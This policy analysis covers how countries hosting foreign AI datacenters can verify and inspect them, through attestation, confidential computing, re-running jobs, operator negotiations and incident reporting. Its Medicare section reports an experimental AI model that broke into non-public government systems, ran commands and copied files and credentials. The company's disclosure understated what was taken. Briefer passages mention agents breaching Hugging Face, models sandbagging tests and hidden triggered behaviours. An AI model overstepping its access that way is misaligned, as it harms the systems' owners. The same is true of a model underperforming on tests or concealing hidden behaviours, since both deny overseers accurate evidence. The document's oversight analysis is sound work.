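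The hardest problem for a middle power is that the root of trust, which every other check relies on, belongs to a foreign chipmaker. Nvidia installs the key, signs the certificates, writes the chip's firmware and supplies the firmware's expected hashes. Much of that firmware is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to work out parts of the system from patents and messages between components. For confidential computing, the AI chip also needs a compatible main processor, usually from Intel or AMD, which are American too.

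If the US government secretly ordered a chipmaker such as Nvidia to certify altered firmware, the signatures would still be valid. A host country can compare attestation reports with physical inspections and power readings, which do not rely on the chipmaker's keys. It can also run its own verifier and keep dated copies of the approved hashes to detect changes. None of these precautions would reveal a hidden function that was in the chip from the beginning.

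Attestation works today for individual chips and servers, but a datacenter also contains switches, storage and management systems. In the 2025 talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne described the existing tools as a patchwork that still needed research and common standards before it could cover a whole site. Nvidia now says its Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs. But a talk on Nvidia's technology at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still described it as a challenge to attest all the chips and switches in a rack as one system.

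### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to stop administrators from copying readable data out of memory while a chip is working on it.

Suppose a health ministry wants a model at a foreign-run site to summarise patient records. The operator starts a protected virtual machine. The main processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never holds. The ministry's verifier checks attestation reports from the processor and the AI chip. If both are acceptable, the ministry sends the protected machine the key to decrypt its records. The hardware encrypts the data again whenever it passes between the processor and the AI chip, and the ministry receives an encrypted summary. The operator's administrators can start and stop the machine, but they should see only encrypted data.

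This is the best technical evidence a host can get that the operator cannot read its data during use, but it depends on the software inside the protected machine. That software can read the patient records, and a malicious version could send them somewhere else. Someone therefore needs to examine the software before the ministry accepts the hash.

Another weakness is that the operator possesses the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes data as encrypted in the AI chip's memory. But Gu and colleagues, who studied the earlier H100, explain that data in that memory has to be readable while the chip is working. The chip protects it mainly by blocking access from outside.

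Nvidia's protection is not meant to stop someone from taking a chip apart to read its memory. Doing so is difficult and could easily destroy the chip, so an ordinary cloud customer can reasonably accept the risk. The risk is greater for a host that distrusts the operator or its home government, because they can experiment on as many chips as they like. Researchers have also found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines, so the host should check that the operator has installed the latest fixes.

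Confidential computing doesn't prevent a shutdown, because whoever controls the machine can still turn it off. It can also make it harder for the host to detect undeclared work by the operator, because inspectors can't see inside a protected machine. The host could respond by requiring attestation reports from every protected machine on the site, which would identify the software each one had loaded without revealing customers' data.

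The loss of speed is fairly small. Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight Nvidia Blackwell chips with the protection on and off. The protection slowed model serving by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% when they did not. Training slowed by 10–13% because the chips had to encrypt the large amount of data they exchanged. Both work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in a low figure, and they did not test whether the protection withstands attacks. At a site with $3 billion of chips, a 3% loss of speed is equivalent to losing $90 million of chips, so the host and operator should agree who bears that cost.

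### Re-running samples of declared work

A host can check whether a declared job ran as described by repeating part of it. During a training run, the operator regularly saves the weights, along with the code, data and settings it used since the previous save, and immediately gives the host a hash of each record. The host later chooses one interval between saves at random. Trusted chips repeat the work from the interval's starting weights and compare the result with its final weights. The operator handed over the hashes before it knew which interval the host would choose, so it can't rewrite that record afterwards.

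At a site that serves models, the trusted chips would repeat a random selection of requests and compare the answers with the originals. This could reveal whether the operator had replaced the promised model with a cheaper one.

Even when the operator is honest, repeated runs of the same computation do not always match exactly, because chips round numbers and the order of additions can affect the rounding. For example, a chip that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 1,000.8 to 1,001. Large groups of chips may add numbers in a different order each time.

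The host therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could try to exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control the variation, but their list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool the check.

Finding a place to re-run the work is also difficult. The operator will not want to send its weights to a government computer, and the host cannot rely on chips that the operator controls. Scher and Thiergart say the answer is a datacenter both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". A small secure room at the operator's site might be enough for some checks. To repeat 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip site at the same speed, the room would need about 1,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million, so the host would probably want the operator to pay.

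Re-running a declared job can show that the operator described it falsely, but not detect jobs the operator never declared. The host still needs power and network measurements to detect those.

### Why model weights resist inspection

An examiner can find the line of source code that checks a password, but a single weight in a model has no clear meaning on its own, because the model's behaviour depends on how billions of weights combine. Someone could read every weight without learning whether the model gives sound medical advice or misbehaves when its input contains a particular phrase.

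A hash can identify the model. If the host has tested a model and recorded its hash, suitable attestation can show that a machine later loaded the same file. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so the hash can't show whether the change is trivial or dangerous. An operator can also alter a model's behaviour without changing the weights by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request. Ruiloba warns that users may not know when this happens. The host should therefore record the hash of the system prompt too.

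The host has to test the model to learn how it behaves, much as it would test a binary that came without source code. No set of tests can cover every input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible sequences of 20 words, and a hidden behaviour might appear in response to only one of them. A model may also perform worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of testing models.

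Scher and Thiergart judged that the science of testing was too immature to establish many important properties of a model, even if the host could be sure it had the right one. A host can still learn a lot from tests based on its own uses, such as summarising medical records in its national language. The host should repeat these tests whenever the hash of the model or its system prompt changes.

### How soon the checks could be ready

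Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. One of the quicker projects was a secure processor that would sit beside an existing AI chip and monitor it. They thought engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the most readily available methods because they require little new technology, though their effectiveness depends on what staff know and whether they tell the truth.

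Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on datacenter computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. One approach would require special monitoring hardware in the datacenters and a separate facility, checked by both sides, for analysing confidential data.

These studies were about agreements between states that might use their intelligence agencies to cheat. A host may have an easier task if the operator wants to keep its permit, but the host may also need to detect much smaller jobs. The 2026 experiments on power draw are useful progress, but they used single chips or simulated datacenters, so a host opening a site in 2027 should not rely on power measurements as its main safeguard.

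Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors with continuous access, supported by cameras, sensors, chip-based checks and re-running, could control a declared site. If inspectors can't settle their doubts, the last resort is a complete shutdown. That may suit a treaty against dangerous AI, but it would seriously harm a host whose hospitals use the site.

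### What security standards miss

Requiring the operator to meet an existing security standard would save the host a lot of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined how well the main standards fit a datacenter that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. These standards included security controls from NIST, the American standards agency; the international standard ISO 27001; and SOC 2, a type of audit common among cloud companies. It found that many of their rules were still essential, but that the standards were not designed for AI training.

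Many of the rules rely on defenders inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves the site. But during training, a huge amount of data moves between chips inside the site, often too fast for ordinary security tools to examine. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of the weights that operators save during training. Operators need these copies to recover from failures, but anyone who steals one has a portable copy of the model.

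Management systems are another gap. Servers contain small controllers that give administrators remote access, and an intruder who takes over the management network may be able to spread through the whole cluster. The servers also depend on firmware from a few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand changes. Outside classified facilities, the standards rarely include strong protection against signals that leak from equipment.

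The standards also lack common terms for incidents such as the theft of model weights or tampering with a training run, which makes it harder to write reporting rules that every operator will understand the same way. Responding to an incident is also difficult, because stopping a large training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding rules for AI. It also recommends that operators give checkpoint storage and management networks their strongest protection and prepare response plans for AI-specific incidents. A host could write these recommendations into a permit now, but they are mainly designed to protect the operator's property from spies, thieves and disloyal staff. The host would still have to add its own checks on the operator,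 such as attestation reports sent directly to the host's verifier.

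## Negotiating access with the operator and its government

A host can fit a meter to a datacenter's supply cable without the operator's consent. Almost every other check needs the operator's agreement, and some also need its home government's. How much a host can inspect therefore depends a good deal on what it can offer in return and when it asks.

### What a host can offer

Operators care most about how soon a site can start work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how various changes would affect a 100-megawatt site in the United States, which they value at roughly $10 billion over twelve years.

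| Change | Effect on the site's value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | Loses about $550 million |
| Opening three months late | Loses about $178 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | Loses about $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | Loses about $338 million |
| 5% more revenue | Gains about $850 million |

The estimates are tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private, but they suggest that governments often offer the wrong incentives. Cheap electricity and tax breaks are expensive for the public, while a faster permit and grid connection may cost little and be worth more to the operator. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that projects typically take 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. If the German government could cut a year from that, it would have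 something valuable to offer in negotiations.

Inspection is cheap by comparison. A centre with 40 examiners would cost $10 million a year, or $120 million over the twelve years. The operator of a single 100-megawatt site would gain more than that by opening three months sooner. The host could offer a fast-track permit on condition that the operator pays for the examiners, and the operator would still gain overall. The inspections must not delay the opening, though, because a delay could cost the operator more than the examiners' entire budget.

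A host can also promise that its ministries and hospitals will buy computing from an operator that accepts inspection, and bar them from using one that refuses. Offering land is less persuasive because land is a small part of a datacenter's cost. Chips and other computer equipment make up about 80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so a host with a large investment fund can help most by paying for some of this equipment.

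### How the bargaining position changes

Before construction, the operator can still choose another country. In the model, the UAE is the best location, but a site there is worth only about 3.5% more than one in the United States. With differences this small, a host country that asks for much more than its rivals may lose the project.

Researchers disagree about how the host's bargaining position changes after the site opens. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that it improves once a foreign company has built something it can't take away, such as a mine. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a datacenter company that has sunk capital in its territory than with one that serves it from another continent.

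A host that wants a site for that reason is still better off negotiating access before the site opens. By opening day it has already granted the permit and the grid connection, so it can no longer offer them in return for access. Once hospitals rely on the site, the operator is unlikely to believe a threat to close it. The operator also has less money tied up in the site than a mining company would, because most of its spending is on chips that it could remove and would have to replace within a few years anyway.

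The host regains some influence whenever the operator wants to expand its site or replace its chips, so an operator that plans to grow is easier to negotiate with than one whose site is finished.

### Why Huawei accepted so much inspection

Huawei badly needed Britain's approval when the two negotiated. American politicians were warning companies against Huawei, and a good verdict from British intelligence could reassure customers in other countries. British phone companies could also buy from Ericsson or Nokia instead. Huawei therefore had good reason to pay for the evaluation centre in Banbury and let its staff see source code.

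An American AI company has less need than Huawei did to prove it can be trusted, because few companies can offer frontier models, several countries are competing for those companies' datacenters, and most middle powers already use American cloud services. A host is more likely to get Huawei's level of cooperation from a newcomer that wants a first customer it can cite to others, or from a company that has started losing government contracts because of its nationality.

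### Microsoft's arrangement with G42

Microsoft's agreement with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, is the best-documented AI deal between an American operator and a Gulf company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board (Chavez, 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). American officials had worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei.

Microsoft and G42 signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, though the US and UAE governments helped negotiate it. It commits the companies to follow American export rules, raise their security standards and prevent the diversion of American technology. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks its commitments, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of in a UAE court.

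G42 also agreed to identify its customers and exclude Chinese ones. It separately removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. G42 owns the building, and Microsoft runs the cloud and AI software inside it.

Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement, so it may contain undisclosed promises to the UAE. It also seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, not G42's other AI projects.

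### The Gulf agreements with the United States

In May 2025 the two governments announced a much larger project in Abu Dhabi under a new technology partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. Work began on the first datacenter, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE. According to Chavez, G42 pays for and builds the site, and American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are expected to run the AI systems.

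A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed exports of up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year to the UAE. Although the UAE was paying for much of the construction, American companies operating there would run about 400,000 of the chips, and the other 100,000 would go to G42. Chavez expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, and to require logs, audits and American inspection rights.

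Saudi Arabia made two deals through HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company. Amazon will run the cloud software at one project, while HUMAIN builds AI models on it. HUMAIN will buy Nvidia chips for the other project, starting with 18,000, and run the datacenters itself. The second deal gives Saudi Arabia much more control because HUMAIN is buying machines instead of a service. As of October 2025, neither deal had a published security agreement.

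In July 2026 the US government relaxed its export rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE government, approved local companies and approved American AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but to stay on it they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. They are presumably G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* names both as beneficiaries, along with the investment company MGX, which the rule treats separately.

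Nearly all the published security promises run from the UAE's side to the American side.

| Commitment | Given by | Given to |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers and exclude Chinese ones | G42 | Microsoft |
| Prevent the diversion of chips | UAE government and G42 | US government and Microsoft |
| Leave the cloud software under Microsoft's control | G42 | Microsoft |
| Accept logs, audits and inspections (expected in 2025) | Companies receiving chips in the UAE | US government |
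| Become a US company or reapply for approval | Two Emirati AI companies | US government |
| Supply chips without a licence | US government | UAE government and approved companies |
| Invest $1.5 billion | Microsoft | G42 |

The UAE did well commercially, receiving investment, chips, ownership of the buildings and easier access to American military and space technology. But no published term lets it inspect the systems that American companies run, see their logs or receive a warning before a shutdown. It could also lose its access to chips quickly. According to the Federal Register notice, the US government could issue the rule granting that access without advance notice or public comment, so it could probably withdraw the rule the same way.

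The Gulf states are an imperfect guide for other middle powers. The UAE needed American permission for each large purchase of chips and had to reassure American officials who worried about its links to China. The US licence requirement for the most advanced chips formally applies worldwide, but the government enforces it only for certain countries and for companies based in them. Allies such as Germany and Australia can therefore concentrate on bargaining with the operator, although the US could start enforcing the requirement against them without writing a new rule.

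### Who runs the site

The choice of operator affects inspection more than any single clause, because the operator holds the administrator accounts and the logs.

| Arrangement | Who administers the machines | What the host gains | What remains outside its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | The foreign company | The quickest access to frontier AI | Accounts, logs and updates |
| Domestic company under licence | The domestic company | Its own staff see the records | Foreign chips, updates and model weights |
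| Joint facility | Staff from both countries | People present during daily work | Tasks and decisions made abroad |
| Digital embassy | The guest state or its contractor | Fees and a closer relationship with the guest | Almost everything inside the protected area |

Several European governments have encouraged the licensed model. Chavez gives the examples of Bleu, a French company that uses Microsoft's cloud software, and a partnership between Germany's T-Systems and Google Cloud. Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini. If Microsoft has no access to Bleu's customer data, an American court order to Microsoft should achieve little, but Bleu still depends on Microsoft for updates.

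Germany's earlier experience shows that this independence can be expensive. From 2016, T-Systems acted as trustee for a separate German version of Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's staff needed T-Systems' permission to reach customer data. The service cost more than the ordinary one and lacked many newer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

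The licensed model is harder to use for AI because a developer may refuse to give a local company its model weights. Confidential computing could help by letting the developer load encrypted weights into protected machines that the local company runs but can't read. The local company would control the building, the power and most of the accounts, but the host would still need another way to check what the protected software does.

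A domestic operator may become a foreign company. If G42 becomes a US company to keep its access to chips, the UAE will still have more influence over it than over Microsoft, but American courts and officials will have more influence over it than they do now.

A digital embassy puts a datacenter, or part of it, under another state's law. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. Luxembourg's officials need permission to enter the Estonian area, much as they would at an embassy. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow several versions of this, including one that applies foreign law to customers' data in a datacenter run by a local company.

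This status appeals to a country that wants to store its data abroad, but the host country gives up most of its right to inspect. The host could limit this loss by granting the status to a few racks instead of a whole site, and by keeping the right to count the machines and measure their power use.

### Pine Gap

Australia has hosted a secret ground station for American intelligence satellites at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, since 1970. The two governments agreed in 1966 to build it. Australians now make up roughly half the staff, and an Australian is deputy chief.

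The Australian government didn't have this access from the start. Desmond Ball, an Australian scholar who studied the base for decades, found that the Americans at first kept Australian staff out of the section that analysed the signals. Australians gained much wider access only about ten years after the base opened.

Under Australian policy, the base operates with Australia's "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then the defence minister, explained the phrase to parliament in 2013. Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail every capability and activity on its territory. Concurrence means that it has approved the presence of a capability, but not necessarily each task. Australia could therefore know about and approve the base's ability to locate radio transmitters without approving the search for a particular one.

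Outsiders can't check how well this works. In 1999 the government refused to give details of the base to a parliamentary committee reviewing the treaty, and the committee turned to Ball for an account. The public has to rely on ministers, who have strong reasons to defend the alliance.

Pine Gap suggests that a country hosting an AI datacenter could usefully demand to have its own cleared employees on every shift, with working accounts, instead of occasional visitors. These employees would notice changes that an inspector could miss. They might still see less than the Australians at Pine Gap, because an AI company can run the machines from a control plane abroad. The host would then also need staff where the control plane is run, or a rule requiring the company to run it from inside the country. The United States also had a reason to share Pine Gap that an AI company may lack, since it wanted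 that location for its satellites and could not easily move the base.

### How much to depend on foreign operators

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers can't match American and Chinese spending on frontier AI and should import it. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with developers, because an ordinary subscription lets a company change its prices and models at will. He warns that the supplier may raise prices, reduce the supply when computing power is scarce, or cut the country off.

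A country can resist high prices by making it easy to switch between models. It can protect itself against shortages by buying from sites in several countries, though it can't stockpile AI as it can oil. No contract removes the danger of a complete cutoff, so Leicht suggests a secure national site for defence and intelligence work and, as a fallback, a less advanced developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral.

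His argument is convincing on cost, but he says little about how a country could tell whether the supplier was keeping its promises. He notes that exporters can always pretend there is a shortage. A framework agreement would therefore need independent measurements of speed and quality, and preferably a right to see how the operator allocates its chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build AI infrastructure together under American leadership. They argue that the United States can't build enough at home because electricity is limited and local opposition is growing. The country also depends on its allies for essential equipment, including Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines. A coalition could approve members' projects faster and agree on common rules for reporting incidents, so each host wouldn't have to negotiate its own.

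The plan requires allies to trust American leadership, which some doubt. The paper describes those doubts as understandable but American technology as indispensable. Its support for Leicht's position is not fully independent, because Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote a report with Leicht on promoting American AI exports.

The Brookings scoping paper considers, from the American side, which kinds of work can safely go to which countries. It treats the development of frontier models as especially sensitive but doesn't conclude that this work must stay in the United States. If American officials decided that it must, middle powers would mostly get sites that serve finished models. That might suit many of them, since these sites can still run public services. The host country would still want to inspect the sites. It could also sort its own work by sensitivity and keep the most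 sensitive systems on a national site.

Others want to avoid foreign operators altogether. This is the simplest answer to the problem of access, because a government can license and inspect a domestic company, question its staff and prosecute its directors. But domestic companies can be slower to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for large AI datacenters. A year later, nobody had begun construction. By contrast, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips by December 2025.

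Much of this disagreement comes from treating the choice of models, chips and operators as a single decision. Leicht's case against building national frontier models is strong, but it doesn't follow that a foreign company must run the machines. A country can import the chips and license the models while a domestic company holds the administrator accounts. The country could still be cut off from the chips or models, but this arrangement would solve a large part of the inspection problem.

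### The American threat of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build datacenters abroad, saying "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He argued that China would otherwise take the datacenters, and said he would not allow a proposed one in Finland.

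Trump gave no rate, start date or list of companies for the planned penalty. According to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), he also said he had not yet told his officials. No official proposal appears to have followed by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, which Democrats will control from January. The administration could get a similar result without Congress by tightening export controls on chips.

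The threat seems inconsistent with the July rule, which made it easier for American companies to equip sites in the UAE. Many Americans also disagree with the threat. On 30 November, Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026) recommended global partnerships in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*.

Even if no law passes, the threat of a tax probably weakens the bargaining position of countries still trying to attract a site, because operators can now cite the extra risk of building abroad and ask for better terms. A fairly low tax could change where they build. The UAE's 3.5% advantage is worth about $350 million on a 100-megawatt site, so a tax above that amount would make the United States the better location.

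If the home government's tax applied only to new construction, countries with existing sites might gain bargaining power, because their sites would be harder to replace and the operator would have more reason to keep their governments happy. A tax on all foreign sites would weaken those countries' position and might persuade some operators to leave. Hosts can't know which to expect, so a permit signed now should specify who pays any penalty from the home government and keep the inspection rights in place whatever happens.

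Trump also advised American towns to welcome datacenters and "make them pay you". According to ABC News, technology companies facing local opposition have promised to accept fewer subsidies and keep fewer secrets. Foreign governments could also follow Trump's advice, because opposition in the United States makes good sites abroad more valuable to operators.

### A shared inspection body

Middle powers could improve their position by inspecting together. They would save mainly on skilled staff. If six countries each hired 20 examiners, they would employ 120 people in total. A shared centre with 40 examiners, plus five local inspectors in each country, would employ 70. At $250,000 a person, the annual cost would fall from $30 million to $17.5 million, and the centre could afford specialists that no single member would employ full time.

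Operators would also benefit, because showing their control software to one team instead of six would reduce their work and the risk of leaks.

Countries can share inspection work, as they do for nuclear material. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, have checked civil nuclear material in member states since about 1960, including in countries other than their own. Their task is easier than inspecting software in one respect, because they can weigh and count the material, whereas software changes constantly and an examiner can take a copy away.

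Secrecy would probably cause the most trouble. An American operator might trust British examiners but not Indian ones, and members might suspect one another's examiners of collecting flaws for their intelligence services. The centre could restrict the most sensitive code to a few people acceptable to every member and the operator. It would also need a rule for telling all members about a serious flaw at the same time.

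Members would also compete for the same datacenters, so each would be tempted to offer an operator lighter inspection in return for a new site. To keep the shared standard from becoming worthless, they would need to agree on a minimum that no member could waive, such as live access logs and the right to rebuild the control software from its source code.

The group's bargaining power is hard to estimate. In 2025 the United States and China had nearly 90% of the world's advanced AI computing, so operators could do without most other countries for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that even a single-digit share would give a group of hosts real influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. But doing so would also cut off the hosts' own users, so refusing permission for new sites is a more believable threat. Members that make chips or chipmaking equipment would have further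 influence, though using it could provoke American retaliation.

Negotiations could start with an existing group of countries. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reports that ten countries signed a declaration in November 2026 against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. The declaration is mostly about protecting technology, which is the American priority, so the other nine could ask for help with inspection in return for enforcing it.

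Nine countries with such different alliances would struggle to agree on who may read an American company's code. Two or three that already share intelligence and host the same operator, such as Australia and Britain, could start sooner, beginning with the control software. Other countries could join later if they accepted the same minimum terms and the same limits on who sees the code.

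## Overseeing a running site and preparing for loss of service

An inspection before opening can only establish how the site works at that time. The operator will keep updating software, replacing chips, taking on new customers and hiring staff, and each change can undo something the inspectors approved.

| Change | How it can undo an earlier check | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The machines no longer run the program that examiners reviewed | The rebuild and the comparison of hashes |
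| New chips | The inventory and the expected power readings are out of date | The count, laboratory samples and power measurements |
| New customers or jobs | A site that the host approved for serving models may start training them | The comparison of job records with power use |
| New staff | People whom nobody has vetted hold administrator accounts | Vetting and a review of every account |
| New maintenance contractor | Another company can log in to the cooling or power controls | A search for outside connections |

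If a fifth of the staff leave each year, about half of the people vetted before opening will still be there after three years. The host's inspectors will leave too, so they should write down how they did each test.

Power, cooling and security systems are easy to overlook because computer specialists rarely deal with them. The law firm WilmerHale advises American developers to find out where these systems get their updates and who services them. The firm is worried about foreign adversaries in American datacenters, but a host can ask the same questions about a foreign operator's contractors.

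### A yearly cycle of checks

The permit should require the most notice for the changes that could do the most harm. The host might ask for 60 days' notice and the right to refuse before the operator installs a new generation of chips or a new control plane, or switches from serving models to training them. Ordinary updates are too frequent for that and can go through the automatic rebuild. The permit should also let the operator install an urgent security fix immediately, provided it reports the fix within a day. An operator could abuse this exception, so inspectors should count the urgent fixes and ask for an explanation if the number rises sharply.

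Unannounced visits are good for finding lasting problems, such as an unlisted machine or an empty security post, but much less reliable for brief ones. Suppose the operator breaks a rule on 30 days of the year, and an inspector on site on any of those days would notice. Four visits on random dates would have a 29% chance of catching a violation, and 12 visits a 64% chance. Inspectors should pick the dates by lottery, because if they always visit at the end of the quarter, staff will soon learn to expect them.

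Inspectors can use logs to check what happened between visits. The host's computers can screen every administrator session for simple warning signs, such as a login from a new country or by someone who has left the company. People then need to read a sample of the rest. If there are 500 sessions a day and inspectors read 20 of them, they have a 4% chance of reading any particular one. They would have an 87% chance of reading at least one of 50 improper sessions, but would probably miss a theft that took only one session. Inspectors should also compare the sessions with the change notices. If an administrator changed the software and nobody sent a notice, the operator has broken the agreement, whatever the reason.

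Once a year, and after any major change, the host should repeat the tests that the site passed before opening. Using the same tests makes it easy to see what has got worse. The host should add a few new ones each time so that the operator can't prepare for everything.

The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain recommend some of the same measures in a framework they published in May 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), these include independent audits, continuous monitoring and a log of every request for access to data, which a joint commission could review. The framework is for governments that keep their data and AI systems in another country, so it mainly protects those governments. A host country that distrusts a foreign operator needs much the same evidence, but would have to require it in the permit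 it issues.

### Salt Typhoon

A host can choose its suppliers carefully and still let intruders in through poor daily security. Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the US government links to the Chinese state. By the end of 2024, the White House had identified nine American telecom companies as victims of the group. The hackers stole records of who had called whom and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps.

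The largest victims had almost no Huawei or ZTE equipment in their networks. Some of the routers the hackers attacked came from the American company Cisco. In February 2025, Cisco reported that the hackers had mostly got in with stolen login details and in one case had stayed for more than three years. It also found evidence that they had used a flaw it had patched in 2018. In August 2025, American and allied agencies said that the hackers had succeeded with publicly known flaws and that no use of a previously unknown one had been seen.

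The White House official Anne Neuberger said that a single administrator account at one company could access more than 100,000 routers. An inspector could have found this problem by asking for a list of accounts and what each one could access, but code review would not have fixed it.

The yearly checks on an AI datacenter should therefore include these ordinary matters. Inspectors can measure how many days the operator takes to install a published fix, and check that former employees' accounts no longer work. They can also require a second person's approval before anyone changes more than, say, 5% of the machines at once. The three-year intrusion is a reason to keep logs longer than one inspection cycle, since inspectors with only 12 months of logs could not see how those hackers got in.

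### The Australian Medicare case

Finding an intrusion does not help the host much if the company that finds it waits to report it. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it got into non-public parts of the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and copied internal files. OpenAI said the model did not access individual patients' records.

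Documents from the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in order, show where the time went.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | To 10 September | At least 29 days |
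| From the email's arrival to someone reading it | To 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email's arrival to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | To about 19 September | Nine days |

OpenAI found the breach only because it began reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then emailed its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed login credentials. But its statement of 28 September, reproduced at length in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

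The same review found activity at three other Australian public bodies. OpenAI told one on 10 September, another on 18 September and the third, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the institute.

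In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious attacks and that they did not suit an incident like this one. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

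Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly". The law will need to define "rapidly" as a number of hours. China Telecom's promise to take "all practicable measures" led to years of argument because nobody had defined the phrase.

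The case did not involve a datacenter that Australia hosted. OpenAI's model reached the portal over the internet, and inspectors at a local site might have seen nothing. It is still useful for drafting a notification clause, which could require the operator to:

- report within 24 hours of first suspecting an incident, and send a fuller account within 72 hours
- telephone a duty officer whom the host has named, and keep calling until someone confirms receipt
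- include failed attempts, and harmful actions by a model that nobody intended
- cover anything the company's models do to systems in the host country, wherever the models are running
- tell the host about every affected organisation it knows of, and correct earlier statements within a day of finding an error
- keep the relevant logs until the host agrees that it no longer needs them.

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward to about 15 August, but would not have shortened the 54 days before that. The clause should therefore also require the operator to look for problems, for example by searching its records every two weeks for unexpected contact with the host's government systems. The host also needs to check for reports promptly, because a report that arrives within an hour is of little use if staff check the inbox once a day.

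A country that hosts a datacenter can use the site's permit to enforce such a clause. Australia's debate seems to be heading toward this approach, since The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports closer scrutiny of datacenter approvals after the breach.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's datacenters

On 1 March 2026 two Amazon datacenters in the UAE were hit by Iranian drones. Amazon said the two were "directly struck", and that a drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune (2026)). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region had problems. The outages affected banking and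 payments (Kahn (2026)).

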